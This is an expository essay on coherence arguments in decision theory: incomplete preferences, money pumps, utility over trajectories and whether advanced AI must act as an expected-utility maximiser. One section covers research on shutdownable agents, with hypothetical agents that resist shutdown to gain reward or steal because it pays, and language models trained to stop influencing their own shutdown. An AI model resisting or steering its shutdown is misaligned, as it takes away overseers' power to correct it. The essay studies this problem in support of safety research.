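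An agent can choose between two options without being able to rank them. If it prefers neither, it may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, which makes its preferences incomplete. Thornley distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better. Suppose you have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to the first pot, you will prefer that one, so you were indifferent. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it to the album, even though you would rather have the egg with the dollar than the egg alone. In that case you have a preferential gap.

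The test relies on transitivity. If you ranked the egg and the album equally, and preferred the egg with a dollar to the plain egg, transitivity would make you prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. If you don't, your preferences could be incomplete or intransitive. The coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar shows the same pattern. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish people who can't tell two options apart from people who judge them by more than one standard. Larger improvements help separate the two cases. A few more lumps will settle the coffee drinker's choice, but if adding $1,000 to the egg still leaves you torn between it and the album, an inability to tell them apart is unlikely to be the reason.

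### What replaces a single utility function

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought that, like other axioms, it misdescribed real people, but that it was also hard to accept as a standard for rational ones, because a sensible person may have no view about choices that are very complicated or remote from experience. Aumann showed that a utility function can still be useful without completeness. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the first has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, also find the axiom dubious as a standard. They note that a more popular principle, that rational preferences shouldn't depend on how the options are described, presupposes completeness.

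In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley traced gaps in an agent's preferences to uncertain beliefs. His agent has a range of probabilities and prefers one act to another only if it is better under all of them. Suppose its probability for rain runs from 0.3 to 0.6, and a ticket pays $1 if it rains. The agent will buy the ticket for less than $0.30 and sell it for more than $0.60. At prices in between, it can't rank trading against not trading, and Bewley assumed that it would then keep what it had.

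For lotteries with stated probabilities, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the main theorem in 2004. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, but not necessarily completeness, a set of utility functions represents them, with a gap wherever the functions disagree. Benavoli and colleagues give an example in which two functions score three options:

| Option | First function | Second function |
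|---|---|---|
| P | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| Q | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| R | 9.10 | 8.88 |

Both functions score P above Q, so the agent prefers P. The first function scores P above R but the second scores R above P, so the agent has a gap between P and R. Raising P's second score by 6 would close the gap, but raising it by 5 would not.

The claim that a chooser has complete preferences can therefore be false, and economists have looked for ways to test it. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each alternative an upper and a lower utility, which allows for pairs that a consumer can't compare. They show how an instrumental variable can provide grounds to reject the hypothesis that all consumers have complete preferences, even with only aggregate choice data. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. A test that only makes a language model pick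 one of two options, and never improves either option, can't distinguish an inability to compare them from indifference.

### A pump that permits the loss without forcing it

The usual money pump for completeness comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It knows that it will face these choices:

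1. Keep A, or swap it for B.
2. If it swapped, keep B, or swap it for A−.

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences. If it makes both, it ends up with the egg alone when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

However, the agent's preferences don't require it to make either swap. Money pumps against cyclic preferences work because the agent strictly prefers each move that leads to the loss. Here it can keep A, or swap once and keep B, without acting against any preference. But if it settles each choice by a fresh coin toss, it has a one in four chance of ending up with A−. Over twenty rounds of the same offers, it would have a 99.7% chance of losing at least one dollar.

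Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse to trade B for A−. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can work out what it would do later. Suppose it can take X or go on, and if it goes on it must choose between Y and Z. The policy would conflict with its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z and the policy rules out Y. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, it then also prefers X to Z. An agent that looks ahead would see that both later options are worse than X and take X, so it never faces the conflict.

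Thornley adds that the proof is easy to extend to larger decision trees, which is true if the agent takes its own policy into account when it looks ahead. Suppose someone offers the agent the album with a dollar, then the egg with a dollar, and finally a choice between the plain album and the plain egg. If it turns down the first two offers, both remaining options are worse than something it has refused. It has to foresee this at the second offer and take the egg with the dollar, which it can do without acting against any preference.

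Gustafsson holds that past decisions are not in themselves a reason to choose one way now, so his objection to resolute choice applies here too. But it is weaker in this case, because Thornley's agent uses its past only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open, whereas the resolute agent in Kahneman and Tversky's example had to turn down 3,000 when, on Gustafsson's view, it preferred to take it. Even if using its past this way is irrational in some sense, a machine can do it, and the coherence argument is a prediction about how machines will behave.

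### The formal results

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a similar idea into a set of theorems. An agent is "unexploitable" if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is "opportunistic" if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit that. The pump with the egg and the album threatens only opportunism. Petersen calls an agent with both properties invulnerable.

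Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this is enough for invulnerability, whether the agent reconsiders its favourite plan at every step or predicts its later choices and works backwards. Working backwards is not enough without the comparison at earlier points. The theorems also cover chance events. They require that no cycle of "at least as good as" rankings contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

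The economist Michael Mandler had reached a related conclusion in 2005, for agents that keep what they have unless someone offers them something they prefer. Such an agent refuses to trade the plain egg for the album, and refuses to trade the album for the egg with a dollar. Since it will always take the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, its choices form a cycle. Mandler showed that choices like these need not lead the agent to a worse outcome by its own preferences. An observer who ignored what the agent was holding might wrongly conclude that it was easy to exploit.

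These results refute the claim that every agent without an expected-utility representation is liable to pursue dominated strategies, since such an agent can avoid them by following a suitable rule. They don't show that an AI system would follow such a rule.

### Unknown offers and unlucky gambles

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming, and real agents seldom do. He replies that a loss caused by ignorance doesn't count against the agent's preferences, the same standard Gustafsson applies to every money pump. That is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it is less useful for forecasting how AI agents will behave, because developers may penalise a loss whatever its cause.

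The policy also needs less foresight than the proof suggests. Suppose each offer is a swap that the agent can refuse while keeping what it holds. If it accepts every swap for something it prefers and refuses all others, it will never hold something worse than an option it turned down, even if it can't predict a single offer. When it turns an option down, that option isn't better than what it holds. If the option were better than something the agent later traded up to, then by transitivity it would also have been better than the earlier holding. Foresight matters when good offers expire, and then an expected-utility maximiser that doesn't know what is coming can lose out too.

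The policy's wording causes a problem when a gamble goes badly. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for an even chance of $200 or $10, and gets the $10. Someone then offers to exchange the $10 for $20. Read literally, the policy forbids the agent to accept, because $20 is worse than the $50 it refused. Petersen avoids this problem by applying the policy to whole plans. Gambling and accepting the $20 after a loss is a better plan than either taking the $50 or gambling and keeping the $10.

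### Whether the agent ends up looking complete

Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Thornley's post, suggested that an agent following this policy will, if it runs for long enough, look from outside as though its preferences were complete. Once it has turned down the egg with a dollar, for example, it will choose the album over the plain egg from then on, just as if it preferred the album. Internally, it still has incomplete preferences and a memory. People in this debate call the process trammelling. Lucius Bushnaq agreed with Steiner, on the grounds that decision theory is about external behaviour and treats agents as black boxes.

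Thornley replied that a coherence argument can't be only about external behaviour. The prediction is that agents will change what they do to avoid losses, and what counts as a loss depends on what the agent has preferences about. Once that is specified, behaviour can reveal gaps in the agent's preferences. For example, an agent that trades A for B and back again, then declines an improved B, has a gap even if it remembers every trade.

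Petersen gives two further answers. When the agent knows the structure of its choices, it picks one of several acceptable plans at the start. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the water, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up. But its preferences haven't changed, and it could equally have set off towards the hay. When the agent meets choices it had never considered, Petersen proves limits on how far its preferences can become complete in practice. They can become more complete only if new options appear, and even then the number of options that the agent can't compare with each other sets a permanent upper bound.

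One critic replied that the first answer just moves all the trammelling to the moment when the agent picks its plan. This is fair for any single run, since someone who sees only the mule's walk to the water could describe it as preferring water. But nobody could have predicted the walk from the mule's preferences, because another mule with the same preferences might go the other way.

### Whether the agent would gain by completing its preferences

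Wentworth once thought there was nothing wrong with an agent that refuses to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract this in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that such an agent can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, by precommitting to more complete preferences or modifying itself to have them.

For example, an agent might value both literacy and long life, and accept a change only if neither the number of people who learn to read nor the number who live to sixty goes down. A fair coin toss will decide which of two offers it gets. One would add three readers but reduce the number of people who live to sixty by one. The other would add three people who live to sixty but reduce the number of readers by one. The agent would refuse either offer when it came. If it committed before the toss to accept whichever one came, it would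 expect to gain one reader and one person living to sixty.

| Plan | Expected change in readers | Expected change in people living to sixty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | +1 | +1 |
| Accept only the reading offer | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the longevity offer | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies in such cases. An agent that compares whole plans will reject "refuse both offers" from the start, without changing its preferences. It still doesn't rank the other three plans against one another and may choose any of them. Wentworth and Lorell's criticism applies to an agent that decides separately whether to veto each trade.

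But their argument still has some force. Each of the three remaining plans is best for some fixed exchange rate between readers and people living to sixty. Accepting either offer fits equal weights, and accepting only the reading offer fits a weight of more than three-quarters on reading. If the agent used different weights in different problems, it could end up with fewer readers and fewer people living to sixty than it could have had over the whole series. So an agent of this kind that plans its whole future at once will act much as if it had fixed the weights at the outset, which supports a limited version of the coherence argument. A forecaster can't use this version to predict the weights, and it applies only if the agent cares about sums of measurable quantities and treats all its problems as one.

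### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build agents that let people shut them down. He and others have proved theorems that suggest this is difficult for a useful agent with complete preferences. Such an agent could rank a short life and a long life exactly equally, but then any small improvement to the long life would give it a reason to resist shutdown, and any small improvement to the short life would give it a reason to seek shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between the two lives would still have no preference between them after such an improvement.

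Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the agent must choose at random between lengths and reliably pick a good trajectory of whichever length it chooses.

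Thornley argues that the agent would not also choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. He says a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so in practice both options are lotteries over the same lengths with different odds. If you have no preference between the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the owner to make one of them likelier. In the same way, a POST agent won't give anything up to make one length likelier than another, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

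His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of running for two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time and allows shutdown, because that is better for each length. Thornley proves that neutral agents never resist when resisting is worse for each length in this way, and argues that it nearly always is.

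Gaps alone would not produce this result. Suppose a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, as in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem, and the functions differ on how good it is to run for longer. Resisting shutdown would score higher on some functions and allowing it would score higher on others, so the agent would have a gap between the two and might do either. Thornley has to give up full independence as well as completeness. To get from trajectories to lotteries, he uses a principle called Negative Dominance, which says that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes.

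Another result is more helpful to Thornley. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. However the coin lands, you will have no preference between their contents. But the first box gives you the same chances of the egg and the album as the second, plus a dollar either way. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you must therefore prefer the first box. Neutrality requires the same preference when the prizes are a short and a long trajectory.

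### Training for it

The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

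where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In round 3, the best coins on a long run earn 0.9 and the best coins on a short run earn about 1.11. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices does best by choosing each length with equal probability. The researchers proved that every policy that maximises this reward is also as random as possible between lengths and as effective as possible within each.

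*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. On grids not seen in training, networks trained this way collected more of the coins available at their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that the randomness reduced overfitting.

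The June 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has the results most relevant to shutdown. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between trajectories, then tested them on 500 new prompts structured like the paperclip example. In these prompts, influencing the time of shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each trajectory length.

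| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before → after | Share of prompts where that was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The training had only involved choices between trajectories that were certain to occur, so this is some evidence that what the models learned carries over to lotteries. Both models ended up further below 50% than randomness would explain, so they hadn't simply become more random. But a neutral agent would never accept a loss to influence shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability of 23% or more. Llama also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for each trajectory length. The models were choosing between labelled options in a text, which is very different from being able to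 interfere with their own off switch.

### Objections to the proposal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent perform worse. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for it, they will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores how paying affects the chance of jail. A neutral agent similarly ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

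Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. A conventional agent gets 4, while a neutral agent gets 3 on average. If the second coin is worth 100, the conventional agent gets 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. Both agents get the maximum score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, because it only compares what an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

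Thornley replies that neutral agents can still make long-term investments. Under an extended version of Neutrality, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the odds of running for each length of time as fixed. If it can earn $1 now or $3 at the next step, it may wait for the $3, since it doesn't treat an early shutdown as certain. But he accepts that such an agent can be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Theft makes shutdown 99% likely and honest work makes it 1% likely. Stealing yields $3 on average and honest work yields $100, but the neutral agent steals because it gets a dollar more however long it runs. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a reasonable safeguard against mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but less so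 against a first mistake that does lasting harm.

Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown problem is hard enough to justify the drawbacks. An agent with some concern for human preferences could treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard for cases where training has failed to produce that concern, so its value depends on how likely such failures are. It also depends on whether POST is easier to instil reliably than good values, which Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested.

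A neutral agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the original wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing in order to postpone its own shutdown. But in the discussion of the June results, someone replying to this objection conceded that POST alone gives no guarantee that this won't happen.

### Gaps in what people want

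Benavoli and colleagues argue for incomplete preferences on different grounds. In their model, a machine tries to serve a person whose preferences it must learn from their choices. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may then switch it off. The machine always has reason to defer to a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the machine will remain under human supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want.

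Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and those people usually have to pick one. Someone who can't compare two answers may pick the first today and the second tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine that assumes people can rank every pair of options will interpret this switching as a mistake, which weakens its reason to defer to them. They conclude that the machine should allow for several utility functions and let people answer that neither option is better.

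This argument supports representing the gaps in people's preferences, and it doesn't require the machine to be neutral about how long it runs. To handle shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues drop a different axiom, continuity. They give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. Such a ranking can be complete, but it violates continuity, like the preferences of the agent that would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar.

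## What the utility function is defined over

Every money pump ends with the agent holding something it could have had for less. This is a loss only if the agent cares about nothing except what it ends up with. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again. They have wasted the penny if they care only about the last slice and the money, but not if they wanted a bite of each.

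The theorems don't specify what the utility function is defined over. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from a set of outcomes, which can be sums of money, states of the world at one moment, or whole trajectories. Rabin could show that a utility function over money describes people badly because such a function rules out some behaviour. Any behaviour is consistent with a utility function over trajectories unless somebody restricts the function.

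### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows that any policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over trajectories. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. We assign a utility of 1 to each trajectory in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to all the others. The agent is then certain to get 1 by following its policy, and no other policy can get more.

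Shah's own version gives the agent 1 for every step at which it follows the policy. A commenter noticed that if the run may end early, disobeying the policy can score higher than following it. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the first step, but to keep working if the agent is still on after that. Following it earns 1, while disobeying once and then complying for ten steps earns 10. Scoring whole trajectories avoids the problem, and so does Shah's assumption that the run never ends.

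Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, yet both maximise some utility function. The twitching robot differs from a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible, which might guard its power supply so it could keep twitching. Shah's robot could be a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the utility function that fits it assigns the highest utility to trajectories in which it breaks down on Tuesday.

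If utility may depend on trajectories in any way, "advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximiser" is true of every possible machine. Bales therefore rejects the premise that such a forecast helps to predict behaviour. Shah later illustrated the problem with a world without chance and an AI that predicts it perfectly. The axioms about lotteries don't matter there, and the theorem requires only a consistent ranking of outcomes. Anyone who thinks the AI would be just as dangerous in that world has to derive the danger from the ranking alone.

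### Older versions of the problem

Philosophers and economists had met this difficulty before, and Bales cites Philip Pettit (1991), John Broome (1993) and Geoffrey Hodgson (2012). Hodgson distinguishes the claim that people maximise visible payoffs such as money, which experiments have refuted, from the claim that they maximise utility, which no behaviour could refute.

In Broome's best-known example, Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering in the Alps because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the Alps over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice can answer that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is the Alps, so staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the Alps are different outcomes, and he ranks them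 differently.

No choice could reveal that last preference directly, because nobody can offer Maurice "home, having turned down the Alps" without offering him the Alps. The philosopher James Dreier concluded that if we may always divide outcomes this finely, nobody's choices can show that their preferences are intransitive. Shah came across Dreier's essay after writing his own and remarked that Dreier's contains essentially all the same technical content.

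Each of these philosophers proposed a remedy. Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other, so that cowardice counts as a difference but the pattern of static on a television doesn't. Dreier would ask people whether they had the finer distinction in mind when they chose. Pettit would describe options by the properties the agent wants them to have. These proposals are sensible for people but harder to apply to a machine that nobody has built. It might care about something that no rational person would, nobody can question it yet, and its wants are what the forecaster is trying to find out.

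Sen's polite dinner guest, who takes the medium apple when offered three sizes but the small one when offered only small and medium, is another case where the menu seems to change the value of an option. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept, but you would have gone home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. You learn something about your host from the longer menu, so you expect a worse afternoon. Ordinary expected utility allows for that through your beliefs, so we don't need to treat the tea as a different outcome.

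Finer outcomes don't always make a theory empty, as Rhoda's Allais preferences show. No utility function for money alone fits them. Suppose we add an outcome, which is getting nothing after turning down a certain million. We keep her utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the money and give the new outcome −10. The gamble she turned down for a certain million, with its 10% chance of $5 million and 89% chance of $1 million, is then worth

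0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99,

which is less than the 1 she gets from the certain million. In the second choice there is no certain million to regret, so she compares 0.2 for a 10% chance of $5 million with 0.11 for an 11% chance of $1 million, and takes the chance of $5 million. An expected-utility maximiser who hates regret would make both of Rhoda's choices.

This description also makes a prediction, as long as we keep the −10. Given a choice between a certain $1 million and an 80% chance of $5 million, the regret-hater values the gamble at 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 and refuses it, while Rhoda, following Buchak's rule, values it at 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 and takes it. The theory stops making predictions only if we may add a new outcome each time a choice contradicts it.

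In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky likewise sees no mathematical error in valuing a feeling of certainty. He warns that someone who explains their choices this way is giving the feeling more weight than the money or lives at stake. That may be a good reason to choose differently, but it doesn't make the preference incoherent.

### Eight ways round a circle of fruit

In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to prefer each item to the one before, but it might value a banana most at time 1, a carrot most at time 2 and an apple most at time 3, as someone who wanted a varied diet might. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, gives a similar example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited the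 traveller, because the traveller wanted a trip.

We can count how much behaviour each kind of utility function excludes. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and gets three chances to pay a penny and move one step round the circle from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple. It can move or stay each time, so there are eight trajectories. If utility depends only on the final fruit and the money left, and more money is always better, the possibilities are these:

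| Moves | Trajectories | Final fruit | Pennies spent | Could this be the best result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Apple | 0 | Yes, if the agent likes apples enough |
| 1 | 3 | Banana | 1 | Yes, if it likes bananas enough |
| 2 | 3 | Carrot | 2 | Yes, if it likes carrots enough |
| 3 | 1 | Apple | 3 | No, because staying put yields an apple for nothing |

Only one trajectory is impossible for such an agent, but longer observation rules out more. With ten chances to move, 968 of the 1,024 trajectories are impossible. Each of these has three or more moves, and three fewer would have led to the same fruit for less money.

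If utility may depend on the trajectory in any way, all eight trajectories are possible, including the one with three moves. But some utility functions over trajectories are more restrictive than the one over final results. Suppose the agent gets some value from the fruit it holds after each chance, and each fruit's value stays the same from turn to turn. The agent adds up these values and subtracts something for the pennies it spends. An agent that likes bananas best should then move at the first chance and stop, because waiting means holding a worse fruit for a turn and saves no money. Under these assumptions, the only possible trajectories are staying put, moving at the first chance only, and moving at the first two.

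| What utility depends on, besides money | Trajectories excluded |
|---|---|
| The whole trajectory, in any way | 0 of 8 |
| The final fruit | 1 of 8 |
| The fruit held after each chance, with values that may change every turn | 0 of 8 |
| The fruit held after each chance, with the same values every turn | 5 of 8 |

The problem with defining utility over trajectories is therefore that we can assign each one any number we like. Bales explains the circular trades with values that change every turn, and values that can change this way can fit any behavior.

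So far we have watched the agent only once. Now suppose we start it with each fruit in turn, always with 10 pennies, and give it a single chance to move. It pays every time. If u depends only on fruit and money, this requires

u(banana, 9) ≥ u(apple, 10),

u(carrot, 9) ≥ u(banana, 10),

u(apple, 9) ≥ u(carrot, 10).

Each of these choices would be unremarkable on its own. But we assume that more money is better, so u(carrot, 10) is greater than u(carrot, 9), and u(banana, 10) is greater than u(banana, 9). Combined with the inequalities from the choices, these imply that u(apple, 9) is greater than u(apple, 10), which means the agent would rather have its apple with less money. This contradicts our assumption, so no utility function over fruit and money fits all the choices.

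### How economists fix the goods in advance

Economists who test consumer theory decide what the goods are before they look at the purchases. Afriat's theorem applies to any finite list of prices and the bundles someone bought at those prices. A purchase reveals that the buyer ranks the chosen bundle at least as high as every bundle that cost the same or less. Suppose one or more of these rankings, chained together, place bundle x at least as high as bundle y. The theorem's test requires, for every such pair, that x cost at least as much as y whenever the buyer chose y. The data pass if and only if some utility function that increases with the quantity of every good makes each purchase the best the buyer could afford.

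At prices of 1 and 2, a buyer of two goods chooses 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, written (2, 4), and spends 10. The bundle (4, 2) would have cost 8. At prices of 2 and 1, the buyer chooses (4, 2), again for 10, although (2, 4) would have cost 8.

On the first trip the buyer could have had (5, 2.5) for the same 10, which is more of both goods than (4, 2). So

u(2, 4) ≥ u(5, 2.5) > u(4, 2).

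On the second trip (2.5, 5) was available for 10, so

u(4, 2) ≥ u(2.5, 5) > u(2, 4).

These can't both be true. If the buyer had swapped the two purchases, they would have spent 8 each time, and the rejected bundle would have cost 10. The product of the two quantities is a utility function that fits the swapped purchases exactly.

The result assumes that the buyer prefers more to less, that their tastes are the same on both trips, and that prices affect only what they can afford. Without the first assumption, a function that gives every bundle the same number would fit the purchases. This buyer took more of whichever good was more expensive. Someone who enjoys expensive things because they are expensive might consistently shop like that, and a utility function that included prices would fit. Economists who use Afriat's test exclude this explanation by their choice of goods, which might be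 a mistake in a particular market.

Economists can restrict the utility function even when an outcome is an infinite stream of consumption. They often assume stationarity, which means that if two streams begin with the same item, removing it from both doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers an apple followed by endless bananas to an apple followed by endless carrots must then prefer endless bananas to endless carrots.

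### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth told Shah that it is badly misleading to claim that all behaviour maximises expected utility. One of his objections is that we can often find out what a system would do in situations it hasn't met, and that preferences over whole histories then explain less. The fruit example partly supports him, because the choices from three starting points were inconsistent, although each choice was harmless on its own.

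Shah agreed that the theory has content once we know such counterfactual behaviour. He arguably conceded too much, since his own construction begins with the agent's whole policy, which already covers every situation. We can still give the highest utility to "started with an apple and moved", "started with a banana and moved" and "started with a carrot and moved". Knowing more of the agent's choices rules something out only if we also limit what utility may depend on.

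Wentworth's other objection addresses that need. He argues that we can make anything a maximiser only by choosing an uninteresting notion of outcomes and resources, and that real systems have limited resources. A bacterium swimming in search of food has to use its energy efficiently. If we treat food and energy as the goods, we can use a coherence theorem to predict how the bacterium will behave, and if those predictions were wrong, we would learn something about how it evolved. Shah accepted this too. This is the economists' method applied to biology, and it works because biologists already know what bacteria need. Someone forecasting the behaviour of an unbuilt AI would have to specify what plays the role of food for that AI.

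Wentworth developed his position in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), which begins with stored values instead of choices. In its example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and scores points only for the last number. On each turn the player picks one of four operations: double the number if it is a multiple of 5 and otherwise leave it alone, add 2, subtract 1, or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Applied to 23, these give 23, 25, 22 and 70.

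A player who plans ahead can store a value for holding each number on each turn. The value of holding 23 on turn 5 must equal the highest of the values of holding 23, 25, 22 and 70 on turn 6. Suppose those values are 40, 55, 30 and 70. Then holding 23 on turn 5 must be worth 70. If the player has stored 90 instead, no way of awarding points for the last number is consistent with the stored values. We can tell this without knowing which numbers earn points, because how the values must be related depends on the rules of the game, not on the player's goal.

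The conclusion depends on the player caring only about the last number. If holding 23 on turn 5 were itself worth 20 points, the stored 90 would be correct. Wentworth shows that such rewards can justify any set of stored values. He concludes that coherence restricts long-term planning, and that even a rock's behaviour is compatible with short-term utility.

He applies the same idea to a system that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. The swaps are free, so he has to consider ties. If the system picks at random between equally good options, its regular swaps imply strict preferences that contradict one another. If it can break ties in any way, the three foods must have the same value. Ties weren't an issue in the fruit example, because an agent that values money won't pay a penny to swap one thing for another that is just as good.

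One commenter objected that there are possibilities besides a planner and a rock. Bob may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act with honour at every step. Wentworth's conditions don't apply exactly to Bob, since acting with honour is worth something to him on each turn. They might hold approximately if he cares much more about the debt. Wentworth thinks his argument should extend to approximate cases, but he hasn't worked out how. His setting also includes no randomness.

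### Preferring simple utility functions

A utility function is useful partly because it is short. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, and ten numbers can summarise all 45 choices. Shah's construction lacks this advantage because writing down the function requires the agent's whole policy. Several people have therefore proposed calling something an agent only if it is simpler to describe in terms of a goal.

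Orseau and colleagues (2018) make this precise in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, and demonstrate the method on an object moving around a small grid.

Some invented numbers show why such a comparison can succeed. Suppose a robot can move in four directions on a grid of 100 squares. Listing its direction for every square takes 2 bits each, or 200 bits. If it always takes the shortest route to one particular square, naming that square takes 7 bits and a route-finding program might take another 100, for a total of 107. If the robot's directions follow no pattern, naming a goal doesn't shorten the description. If it always goes north, 2 bits describe its behavior, and adding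 a goal would only make the description longer.

Penalising complicated utility functions would not be enough to rule out calling the twitching robot an agent, because the robot maximises a very simple one: 1 if it twitched at every step, and 0 otherwise. That explanation also has to be compared with descriptions that don't treat the robot as an agent, and "it twitches" is simpler still. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) makes this point with computer programs. A program that predicts the robot by modelling the world and searching for the best action would be longer than one that prints "twitch" repeatedly, and no more accurate. Kosoy has proposed a similar definition, which favours simple utility functions that few policies would satisfy as well as the agent's does.

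These definitions do exclude some things, but Shah worries that they include too much. For many people, the best model of a laptop is that it has goals, yet nobody should fear that laptops will take over the world. One reply is that a mouse has goals too, and that danger increases with how effectively a system pursues its goals. A more practical objection is that we must already know a good deal about a system's behaviour to find its shortest description, and we might be able to use that knowledge to answer our questions about its safety directly.

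The theorems don't support the prediction that advanced AI will have a simple goal in this sense, because an agent can satisfy all four axioms with an extremely complicated utility function. The prediction is a substantive claim, but it would need other support, such as evidence that training favours simple goals.

### Whether real behaviour can be incoherent

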